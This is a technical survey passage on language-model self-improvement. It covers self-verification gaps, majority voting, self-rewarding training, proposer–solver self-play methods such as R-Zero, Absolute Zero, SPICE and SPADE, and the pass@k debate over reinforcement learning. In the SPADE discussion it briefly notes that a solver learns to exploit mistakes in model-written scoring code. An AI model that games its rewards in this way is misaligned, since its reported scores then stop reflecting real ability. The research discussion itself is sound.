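Suppose a model starts an answer with "Since" 60 per cent of the time and with "Let" 40 per cent of the time. After "Since" it has three equally likely ways to continue, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 20 per cent. After "Let" it has only one, so that answer has a probability of 40 per cent. At a temperature near zero, the model picks "Since" and produces an answer with a probability of 20 per cent. To find the more probable answer, it would have to compare complete answers.

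The probability of a given answer is easy to compute by multiplying its token probabilities, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it quickly for every model and question. Huang and colleagues prove that if a single answer has a probability above 50 per cent, choosing the most probable token at each step will produce it. Training therefore only has to raise the best answer's probability above 50 per cent.

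They analyse two ways to do this. One is rejection sampling, keeping the highest-scoring of N answers to each question. The other uses reinforcement learning, with r_self as the reward and the usual penalty β for moving away from the original model. With log p as the score, the ideal result of the second method gives each answer a probability proportional to

p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

If β is 1, this squares the probabilities and rescales them. A temperature of 0.5 does the same to single tokens, but here the change applies to complete answers.

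Both methods depend on the original model producing the best answer often enough. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of 1/p(y* | x), where p(y* | x) is the model's probability of answering question x with y*, the highest-scoring answer. If that probability is 1 in 50, the model needs about 50 samples on average to produce y* once. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and computes their probabilities needs more samples as this coefficient grows. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid this problem, but their proof of this relies on strong assumptions about the model's structure.

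The theory does not cover whether the most probable answer is correct. To find out, the researchers had seven models answer questions from six sets covering mathematics, logic and university science. Each model gave 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, and the researchers selected the most probable. This beat a single random answer for every model on every set. Compared with choosing the most probable token at each step, it improved every model on at least one set and at least one model on every set, but some combinations of model and set got worse.

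Two things went wrong in the bad cases. Some models were so poor at a task that their probabilities barely indicated which answers were correct. The most probable answer also tends to be short, because each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on school mathematics because the selection favoured answers without worked steps.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on their own most probable answers, and compared them with the original models choosing the most probable token at each step. The accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini rose by about 19 per cent on the competition problems in MATH, 12 per cent on logic questions and 2 per cent on the school problems in GSM8K. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by about 9 per cent on MATH, with a margin of error of nearly 6. These figures probably overstate the gains, because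 the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising without training, and reported the best version of each model from any point in the training run.

### The generation-verification gap

The value of a model's judgement is measurable before any training takes place. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, do this by comparing a model's answers before and after it filters them. Let f be the model that answers, u(x, y) the true quality of answer y to question x, and J(f) the average quality of f's answers. A verifier g gives each answer a score û_g(x, y), and a function w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reweighted model, f[w(û_g)], gives each answer a probability proportional to f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y)). The generation-verification gap is the improvement this brings:

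gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

In self-improvement the same model does both jobs, so g = f.

Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of questions correctly. When it checks its own answers, it accepts 80 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 of the 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. So 32 of the 50 accepted answers are correct, or 64 per cent, and the gap is 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24.

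A model that is already right 99 per cent of the time can't have a gap above 0.01, however good its judgement is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the most it could have been:

gap_rel(f, g) = average over x of [J_x(f[w(û_g)]) − J_x(f)] / [U_max − J_x(f)]

Here J_x is the average quality of the answers to question x, and U_max is the highest possible quality. If every question is like the one in the example, the relative gap is 0.24/0.60 = 0.40, so filtering removes 40 per cent of the shortfall.

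The gap becomes a real improvement under three conditions. The model's answers to a question must vary in quality, because filtering identical answers changes nothing. The verifier's scores must favour the better answers. And training must teach the model to match the filtered answers closely. If the trained model falls short of them by ε, it still improves by at least the gap minus ε. For example, a gap of 24 points and a shortfall of 2 points would leave a gain of at least 22.

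The next round will probably not bring the same gain, because a verifier's errors usually depend on the answer. If it accepts a persuasive wrong answer once, it will probably accept it again. If the verifier in the example instead made fresh random errors at the same rates each time, accuracy would rise from 64 to 83 per cent in the second round and to 93 in the third.

Suppose instead that 40 per cent of the model's answers are correct and always pass the verifier, 20 per cent are wrong but always pass, and 40 per cent are wrong and always fail. The first round removes the answers that fail, leaving 40 correct answers out of 60, which raises the share of correct answers from 40 to 67 per cent. Every remaining answer passes, so a second round removes nothing and the model cannot improve further using its own judgement.

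### When models can judge themselves

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models, including Qwen, Llama and Yi. They used base models so that later training wouldn't affect the results. Each model gave 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. The researchers tried several forms of judgement. In the simplest, the model labelled an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" served as the score. In others, it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. In another, it compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

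On GSM8K and MATH, the medium-sized and large models improved their answers whenever they reasoned before judging. Nearly every form of judgement failed to help the smallest models, such as Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters, even though they got some questions right. This failure depends partly on the method, since the simple labels gave the smallest Qwen-2 model a gap of 3.4 points with the best-performing cut-off.

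When models scored answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. Song and colleagues conjecture that each doubling of that computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The absolute gap showed no such trend, since larger models also make fewer mistakes for the verifier to catch. Tests in which one model judged another's answers fit this explanation. A stronger verifier increased the gap and a stronger generator reduced it, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

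The type of task also made a large difference. Natural Questions is a set of trivia questions, and the Sudoku puzzles in the experiment were four-by-four.

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia: correct (%) | Trivia: gap (points) | Sudoku: correct (%) | Sudoku: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

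For trivia, the gap stayed under one point at every model size. Song and colleagues explain that a model either learned a fact in pretraining or didn't, and if it didn't, judging its own answers gives it little useful information.

On Sudoku, filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent, but the smaller models gained nothing. Sudoku should be ideal for filtering, since checking a completed grid is much easier than completing one. Yet the smaller models could judge school mathematics, where checking an answer is not so much easier than finding it. The researchers suspect that pretraining data contains many examples of people checking mathematics and few of people checking Sudoku grids. If so, the gain from filtering depends on how well a particular model can check an answer, which is hard to predict from how difficult checking is in principle.

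Song and colleagues also ran the full loop on GSM8K, repeatedly training four Qwen-1.5 models on the answers that passed. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models. With the simple labels, the gap disappeared after one round.

Some of the apparent improvement came from formatting, not judgement. After the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored higher than the filtered answers they had trained on, because they had learned to use the format that the test's marking program required. The program now accepted correct answers that it had previously missed.

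The models' answers also became less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For small k, pass@k rose with each round, as expected when a model becomes more reliable. For large k it fell, so with enough attempts the original model would have correctly answered some questions that the trained model would not. This is probably because the verifier rejected rare correct answers, and training then made them even rarer.

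Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling off with a pair of equations. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers and U_v its uncertainty about the answers it selects, where uncertainty means −log p(y | x) and lower is better. They assume that the difference between the two, G = U_s − U_v, drives both down:

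dU_s/dt = −αE, dU_v/dt = −βE

Here t is training time, and E increases approximately linearly with G. The constant α is larger than β, so the ordinary answers improve faster than the selected ones and catch up with them. Both uncertainties then approach a limit exponentially, so the gains are large early on and smaller later.

Suppose U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.6, α is three times β, and training stops having an effect when the gap between them reaches zero. Then U_s falls by 0.6 while U_v falls by 0.2, and they meet at 0.4. If the model had been a worse judge and U_v had started at 0.8, they would have met at 0.7. The final level therefore depends heavily on how good the model's judgement was at the start.

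Sun and colleagues report that the curves fit several models, but they chose the equations for their shape instead of deriving them from how networks learn. They also measure improvement by the fall in a model's uncertainty. This can overstate improvement, because the training directly reduces the model's uncertainty about its selected answers, and a model that grows more certain of a wrong answer would count as improving. They cite evidence that uncertainty and ability are correlated, but the equations predict when a model stops becoming more certain, which may not be when it stops becoming more accurate.

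They also studied what happens when a different verifier judges a limited number of answers. These judgements improved the final result about as much whether they came early or late in training.

### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

The trivia result suggests that models can't improve their recall of facts by judging their own answers, but a later study complicates this. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out that people often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and ask whether the same is true of language models.

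Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, wrote ten sentences expressing each one, and fine-tuned eight open models on them. During training, they asked the models to name each cure and to judge whether a suggested cure was right. All the models learned to judge the suggestions before they could name the cures. The difference usually disappeared with more training, but it came back when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, because the models forgot how to name the cures much faster than they forgot how to recognise them.

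The same pattern appears in commercial models for facts that are neither very common nor very rare in their training data. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50 per cent of the time when asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones. If these rates also held for its own answers, discarding the ones it rejected would leave 46 of every 100, of which 40 would be correct, raising accuracy from 50 to 87 per cent.

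The real gain would probably be smaller, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores in that test, whereas a model's own wrong answers are the ones it rates most plausible. This may partly explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia. Their questions may also have included many facts that the models either recalled reliably or had rarely seen in training, and judging adds little in either case. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether training on filtered answers improves recall.

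They also found a type of error that such training could reinforce. When they trained models on a new cure for the same disease, the models began to name the new cure but still accepted the old one. None of the training sentences described the old cure as wrong. Such a model would approve its own outdated answers.

Even if self-judgement improves recall, the recalled facts come from text the model has already trained on. To learn new facts, it needs new text, and a model's judgement can help select that text. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a selection from the FineWeb dataset. Meta's Llama 3 70B rated web pages for educational value, and the developers used its ratings to train a smaller program that picked out the most educational pages. Models trained on the selection scored 12 per cent higher on a broad set of exam questions, and 24 per cent higher on school science, than models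 trained on unfiltered text. The data-processing inequality doesn't limit this method, because people wrote the text and the model only chose it.

### Votes and marks

Developers have used a model's own judgement to train it in two main ways. The first is a vote, in which the model answers a question many times, the most common final answer counts as correct, and training rewards the solutions that reach it. Jiaxin Huang and colleagues trained a model on majority answers in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), and test-time reinforcement learning (2025) uses the majority answer to set the reward. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it favours common tokens, while voting counts two solutions as agreeing if they reach the same answer, even in entirely different words.

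Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time on three quarters of the questions. On the rest, it gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 50 per cent (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2). If it learns to always give its most common answer, it will get all of the first group right and none of the second, for an accuracy of 75 per cent. That is a gain of 25 points, but the model no longer gets the second group right even occasionally, and another vote would only confirm its mistakes. Training on majority votes for too long can even make a model collapse.

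Huang, Block and colleagues compared voting with their other scores, without training the model. Picking the most common answer generally improved accuracy more than picking the most probable solution. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, which removes most of the bias towards short answers, generally did too. But voting only works when final answers can match exactly, as numbers or multiple-choice options can. It can't choose among essays, because each would be different and get one vote.

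The other approach, which also works for essays, is to have the model mark its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues trained a model on the results of this marking. Because the same parameters produce and judge the answers, training might also make the model a better judge. In Sun and colleagues' equations, β would then be closer to α, and the improvement would continue for longer.

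When Song and colleagues asked models to mark their answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. A model that gives top marks so readily can't tell a good answer from a slightly better one. Combining several forms of judgement helped somewhat. The largest Qwen-2 model had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points with three forms used separately, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. The forms often gave different results for the same answer, so each caught some mistakes that the others missed.

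*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison between a model's own judgement and a checker. It uses puzzles about groups of people who each either always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from what they say about one another. A program can mark the solutions, so the researchers could train some models with the correct answers and others with only their own verdicts.

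To reduce errors, each model judged the same solution several times. In the basic setting, the researchers treated a solution as good if at least 60 per cent of the verdicts were positive, as bad if at least 60 per cent were negative, and discarded the rest. Training then made the good solutions more probable relative to the bad ones. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters gave these results:

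| Training | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7 |
| Own verdicts, with revised solutions | 42.2 |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1 |
| Own verdicts, from easy puzzles to hard ones | 44.8 |
| Correct answers, one round | 46.6 |
| Correct answers, main comparison | 53.3 |

After one round, using the model's own verdicts raised accuracy by 9.7 points, about 62 per cent of the 15.6-point gain from using correct answers. Further rounds added little. The second raised accuracy to 43.3 per cent at best and the third to 44.1, and with some other settings the third round made the model worse. When the researchers used correct answers in the second round instead, accuracy rose to 53.2 per cent, so the model could still improve considerably on these puzzles when its own verdicts had almost stopped helping.

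Model size mattered here too. The version with 1 billion parameters barely improved, from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent. The version with 12 billion did almost as well with its own verdicts (52.8 per cent) as with correct answers (53.6 per cent). It did this by revising its solutions after negative verdicts, which took a lot of computation. On more varied reasoning problems the gains were modest, and some models got worse.

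In all of these experiments, the researchers measured the result against known correct answers, even though Qi and colleagues hid those answers from the model during training. There is much less evidence of improvement in writing and advice, where nobody has a list of correct answers. Davidson and colleagues cite work in which models preferred the writing of stronger models to their own, even though they couldn't match it. This suggests that models can judge writing better than they can produce it, and training might make use of that gap. But people or another model would have to compare the answers to measure any gain, and Song and colleagues warn that a change in length alone can make answers look better than they are.

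## Models that set their own problems

In Go, self-play gives a program an endless supply of suitable practice. Language models mostly practise on problems that people have written, and a fixed set becomes less useful as the model improves. Since 2025, several groups have tried making the model write the problems too. As proposer, the model writes problems, and as solver, it attempts them. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems that suit the solver's current ability.

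### How to reward a good problem

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use one of the simplest rewards for the proposer. The solver answers each question ten times, and p is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The proposer receives

1 − 2 · |p − ½|

less a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. If five of the ten answers agree, the reward is 1 before the penalty. If nine agree it is 0.2, and if all ten agree it is zero.

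R-Zero aims for questions of middling difficulty because, under GRPO, the solver learns only from groups of answers that include both right and wrong ones. R-Zero trains its solver on groups of five answers. If the solver has a 50 per cent chance of getting a question right, about 94 per cent of groups contain both kinds. The share falls to 41 per cent when the chance is 10 or 90 per cent, and to 5 per cent when it is 1 or 99 per cent. R-Zero also cites a proof that the distance between the solver and an ideal solver is at least proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the chance of success. This also peaks at 50 per cent, but it is only a lower bound, so the solver could still learn more from a harder question.

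*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that favours problems of middling difficulty, though harder ones than R-Zero's does. The reward is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise it is 1 minus the share of successful attempts. With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns 0.875 and one solved four times earns 0.5. Very hard problems earn little on average because the solver usually fails every attempt. If its chance of success on each attempt is 1 per cent, all eight attempts fail 92 per cent of the time. When the chance of success is s, the average reward is (1 − s) − (1 − s)⁸, which peaks when s is about 26 per cent.

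It isn't clear how much these rewards matter. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer for problems without training it, the final score fell only from 46.8 to 45.4, still well above the original model's 39.8. The score fell further, by 3 points, when the proposer wasn't shown its earlier problems, perhaps because the new problems were then less varied. In R-Zero, training the proposer made a larger difference.

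*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticises R-Zero's reward for measuring only how uncertain the solver is. The paper is about models that use tools, and a problem that makes the solver uncertain may not require a tool or teach the model to use one better. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree.

### Where the correct answers come from

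The solver's answers also need to be checked, and Absolute Zero uses a Python interpreter to do this. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Any answer that works is correct, so if the program squares a number and the output is 49, the solver can answer either 7 or −7. The interpreter also lets the model set problems that it can't solve itself, such as Yudkowsky's example of finding two large primes from their product.

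Training on these problems raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on mathematics and programming tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Zhao and colleagues note that the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems scored 48.6. But that model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from the same starting point. Larger models gained more, with the 3-billion-parameter coding model improving by 5.7 points and the 14-billion one by 13.2. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human problems.

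R-Zero sets mathematics questions in ordinary language. It has no interpreter to check the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct, as in majority-answer training. The proposer and solver start as two copies of the same model and train in turn. In each round the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where three to seven of its ten answers agree. This removes easy questions and many badly worded ones, whose answers vary widely. It doesn't remove a question on which half the answers share the same mistake, and the proposer earns the maximum reward for such a question.

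According to the project page for *R-Zero*, three rounds raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.1, and the 8-billion-parameter version's from 49.2 to 54.7. Most of the gain came in the first round (5.5 of the 6.5 points for the smaller model and 4.2 of the 5.5 for the larger). Scores also rose on general reasoning tests, although the models practised only on mathematics questions.

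*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes the answers from documents instead. The proposer reads a passage from the web, writes a question about it and extracts the answer. The solver gets the question without the passage. Unlike R-Zero's proposer, this one can therefore ask about things that the model doesn't reliably know. The method also works outside mathematics and programming. But the proposer can misread a passage. The solver also learns only from questions that it sometimes answers correctly without the document, so it would learn nothing from a fact completely new to the model.

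The researchers trained the models for 640 steps using 20,000 documents. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and general reasoning rose from 35.8 to 44.9, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 43.0 to 48.7. Two models derived from Llama, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, gained 10.5 and 11.9 points. The researchers also ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero, and SPICE did better than both on all four models.

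In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes whole environments, which are programs that present a situation, respond to each action and award points. In a simple six-turn word-guessing game, for example, the program picks the word, marks the letters after each guess and decides whether the player has won. The same format works for tasks in which a model must use software tools over many steps. Such environments are expensive to build by hand, and *SPADE* cites reports that large AI developers have considered spending over $1 billion a year on them.

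SPADE's proposer also writes a hint for each environment. The proposer's reward is the solver's score with the hint minus the solver's score without it. If the solver wins 30 per cent of games alone and 80 per cent with the hint, the reward is 0.5. A trivial or impossible environment earns nothing because the hint makes no difference. But a hint can give too much away. If the game were to guess a random ten-digit number and the hint revealed the number, the reward would be close to the maximum even though the solver could learn nothing useful.

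At 30 billion parameters, the largest model size tested, SPADE beat the best method with a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. It also raised scores on two tests of tool use, by 5.7 and 13.9 points. The interpreter runs the environment's rules exactly as written, but the model wrote those rules. If it makes a mistake in the code that awards points, the solver learns to exploit the mistake.

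### When the gains continue and when they stop

R-Zero improved for three rounds and then got worse. Huang, Yu and colleagues used Google's Gemini to check the majority answers that the 4-billion-parameter solver had trained on. They also tried a version in which one model both set and solved the problems.

| Round | Two models: mathematics score | Two models: correct answers in training data (%) | One model: mathematics score | One model: correct answers in training data (%) |
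|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

By the third round, more than half of the two-model version's training answers were wrong, yet its score was still rising. A separate check with OpenAI's GPT-4o put the share of correct answers higher, though it still fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds. Both checkers may make more mistakes on harder questions, which may explain part of the decline. But the design should also produce some decline. The proposer is rewarded most when the solver's answers are split, and as it finds harder questions, the most common answer becomes less likely to be right.

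Wrong answers don't fully explain why the scores fell. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71 per cent of its training answers were correct, while a model with 4 billion kept improving until fewer than half of its answers were correct. Larger models took longer to decline, but all of them eventually did. The researchers suspect that repeated training on a model's own output also reduces its variety and reinforces its biases.

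In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argues that a model in a closed system, which receives nothing from outside during training, can master any ability if three conditions hold. Its feedback must be informative and agree well enough with an outside observer's judgement of the results. Its experience must cover a broad enough range. The model must also have enough capacity and computing power.

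R-Zero's feedback fails because its majority answers drift away from the truth. Exact feedback isn't enough either if the problems are too narrow. In *CS224R Final Report*, a student project at Stanford, a proposer set arithmetic puzzles that a program could check perfectly. The proposer soon settled on a single, hard level of difficulty. The solver's accuracy then fell during training and ended at 40.5 per cent, compared with 59.0 per cent for a solver trained on a fixed set of puzzles. A small course project is weak evidence about large models, but R-Zero has a similar weakness, scoring more than three points lower in mathematics without its penalty for repetition.

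Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many distinct kinds of task each set contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. A pool of only 175 existing tasks contained 20. When the researchers used that pool to prompt for new tasks, the result contained 29. Even a very capable model may therefore propose a narrow range of tasks, and a small number of outside examples can widen that range considerably.

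Yu and colleagues also argue that a model's own data becomes less useful as training continues, because the proposer keeps returning to things the solver has mastered. Their example is a related method without a proposer, in which a model repeatedly trains on answers it has labelled itself. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one improved from 37.1 to 40.3. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse. The timing is close to R-Zero's, but two methods are too few to suggest a general rule.

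SPICE is the best evidence that outside material can keep a loop going. When Liu, Jin and colleagues tested the step-200 solver on questions from later proposers, its success rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent by step 640. Later solvers improved from 55 to 85 per cent on questions from the step-200 proposer. Both roles were still improving at a stage when R-Zero would have been long past its peak. The run had a fixed length, so it doesn't show how much further the gains would have gone. SPADE also worked best when its proposer could draw on documents and a record of earlier environments.

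Neither of these is a closed system by Schaul's definition. New documents broaden the model's experience, and in SPICE they also supply the feedback. Absolute Zero is closer to a closed system, but its interpreter gives reliable feedback only on questions about programs.

### What "zero data" leaves out

In the titles of Absolute Zero and R-Zero, reasoning from "zero data" means only that nobody supplies problems or answers after pretraining. One of R-Zero's developers nevertheless told VentureBeat that the approach could lead to AI that surpasses humans because it is "no longer limited by the scope of human knowledge or data".

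Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started with random parameters, the models had already learned from a huge amount of human text. Qwen2.5-7B could solve 73 per cent of the problems on one programming test before Absolute Zero began. The later gains also depended heavily on the starting model, and the strongest coding model improved about four times as much as Llama did.

People also designed the setting in which the models practise. Absolute Zero uses Python, a language that people created, and its developers chose the three types of problem and banned certain software packages. They also supplied one example program, which returns its input, though they say the model could have started without it. R-Zero's developers prompt the proposer to act as an expert setter of competition problems, draw on a list of mathematical fields, and write problems that fewer than 30 per cent of advanced high-school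 students could solve. A model can follow these instructions only if it has already been trained on text about mathematics, competitions and students.

Some methods also draw on human writing during training. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls its system data-free, but the system's proposer builds questions from facts it finds with a search engine. SPICE openly relies on documents, and *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) concludes from that reliance that fully self-driven improvement remains an open problem.

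Replacing human problems is still useful, because good ones are expensive. Huang, Yu and colleagues compared R-Zero with the same model trained on human-labelled mathematics problems. Across seven tests, training on the human problems gave an average score of 50.6, training on R-Zero's gave 49.9, and training on a mixture gave 51.0. (Other tables in the paper put R-Zero at 49.1.) The model's own problems were nearly as good as human ones, even though many of their answers were wrong. But people already knew the answers to all the tests, so these scores don't show that R-Zero went beyond human knowledge.

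### Self-play that aims at human data

The term "self-play" can be as misleading as "zero data". Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The method needs a set of questions with answers written in advance, usually by people, but no proposer or checker. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore group it with earlier methods that depend on curated data.

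In each round, the current model writes its own answer to every question. The next version then learns to prefer the human answer to the model's. If y is the human answer to question x, y′ is the model's answer and p_t is the current model, training increases

log [p_θ(y | x) / p_t(y | x)] − log [p_θ(y′ | x) / p_t(y′ | x)]

with less and less effect as the difference grows. The new version then takes over the writing of answers, and the process repeats. The opponent is an earlier version of the model, as in Go, but the human data decides who wins.

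Suppose people give answer A to a question 70 per cent of the time and answer B 30 per cent of the time, while the model gives each half the time. In 35 per cent of comparisons, the human answer is A and the model's is B, and the reverse happens in 15 per cent. Training therefore makes A more likely. Once the model also answers A 70 per cent of the time, each mismatch occurs in 21 per cent of comparisons, so the pushes towards A and B cancel and the model stops changing.

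It would stop there even if B were the better answer, because SPIN never measures quality. Like ordinary imitation training, SPIN is designed to produce a model that reproduces the human distribution. It can still improve a model, since fine-tuning often leaves a gap between the model's answers and its data. But once a model matches its data completely, its answers are no better on average than the ones it copied. Lowering the temperature might still help, as it did for the chess imitators, but that gain would not come from self-play.

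## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

Reinforcement learning on scored answers raises a model's results on mathematics and programming tests. The model may be solving problems it couldn't solve before, or reliably solving problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which of these explains the improvement, and much of the argument concerns one measurement, pass@k.

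### Counting the problems solved in k attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, at least one of k sampled answers is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A test's pass@k score is the average of this probability over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 gives full credit for a problem even if the model gets it right only once in 256 attempts.

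Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Their estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no correct one. If 1 of 4 answers is correct and k is 2, there are six possible pairs, and three of them miss the correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting c/n = 0.25 into the first formula would give 0.44, and this shortcut comes out too low on average.

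Suppose a base model has a 0.02 probability of solving each problem on a test on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 2 per cent, but its pass@256 is about 99 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶). After reinforcement learning, the model solves 80 per cent of the problems with probability 0.9 on each attempt and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is now 72 per cent, and its pass@256 is 80 per cent. The trained model scores higher when each model gets fewer than 80 attempts per problem, and the base model scores higher from 80 attempts onwards. Almost anyone would prefer to use the trained model, even though it solves no new problems and can no longer solve a fifth of those that the base model could eventually solve.

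### The case that nothing new appears

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that another group had trained using GRPO. The six tests ranged from GSM8K's school problems to the AIME contest, and k went up to 1,024.

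The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every test. On a test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Programming problems and problems with images gave similar results. In a training run the researchers did themselves, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

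The base model solved nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also tested the trained model's answers to two AIME problems and found that the base model could predict them about as well as the more typical of its own answers. They concluded that the training makes correct answers easier to sample, but that the trained model's reasoning remains "bounded by the base model". Two problems are little evidence for a claim about all reasoning, so the conclusion depends mainly on the pass@k curves.

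Distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers, gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. In this comparison, imitation expanded the range of problems the model could solve and reinforcement learning did not, the reverse of what the two-stage picture predicts. But the distilled model learned from a much stronger model, while the one trained with reinforcement learning had only its own attempts to learn from.

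There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty β for moving away from the starting model has an ideal result, the one that unlimited training would reach. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives a general formula for how it changes the probability of success on a problem. In the simplest case, if p is that probability before training and q the probability after it, then

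q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

With β = 0.1, the odds of success grow by a factor of about 22,000. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 rises to 96 per cent, but a rate of 1 in a billion rises to only 1 in 45,000. A smaller β allows larger changes, but the model must still produce a correct answer before it can learn from it. If it writes 16 answers to a problem on each of 10,000 occasions, it has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of producing a one-in-a-billion answer.

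Under the formula, training raises the odds of success on every problem that the base model can solve at all. If a trained model stops solving some of those problems, the cause must be a difference between real training and the idealized training that the formula describes.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured gains and losses separately by recording which questions each model answered correctly at least once. In most tests, the models had thousands of attempts per question. The questions covered mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual knowledge.

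| Model after reinforcement learning | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes are luck. If a model's chance of success on a question is 1 in 4,096, all 4,096 attempts will fail 37 per cent of the time, so a second test of the same model could show a gain or a loss. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could easily explain 16 gains against 23 losses, but not 48 against 175.

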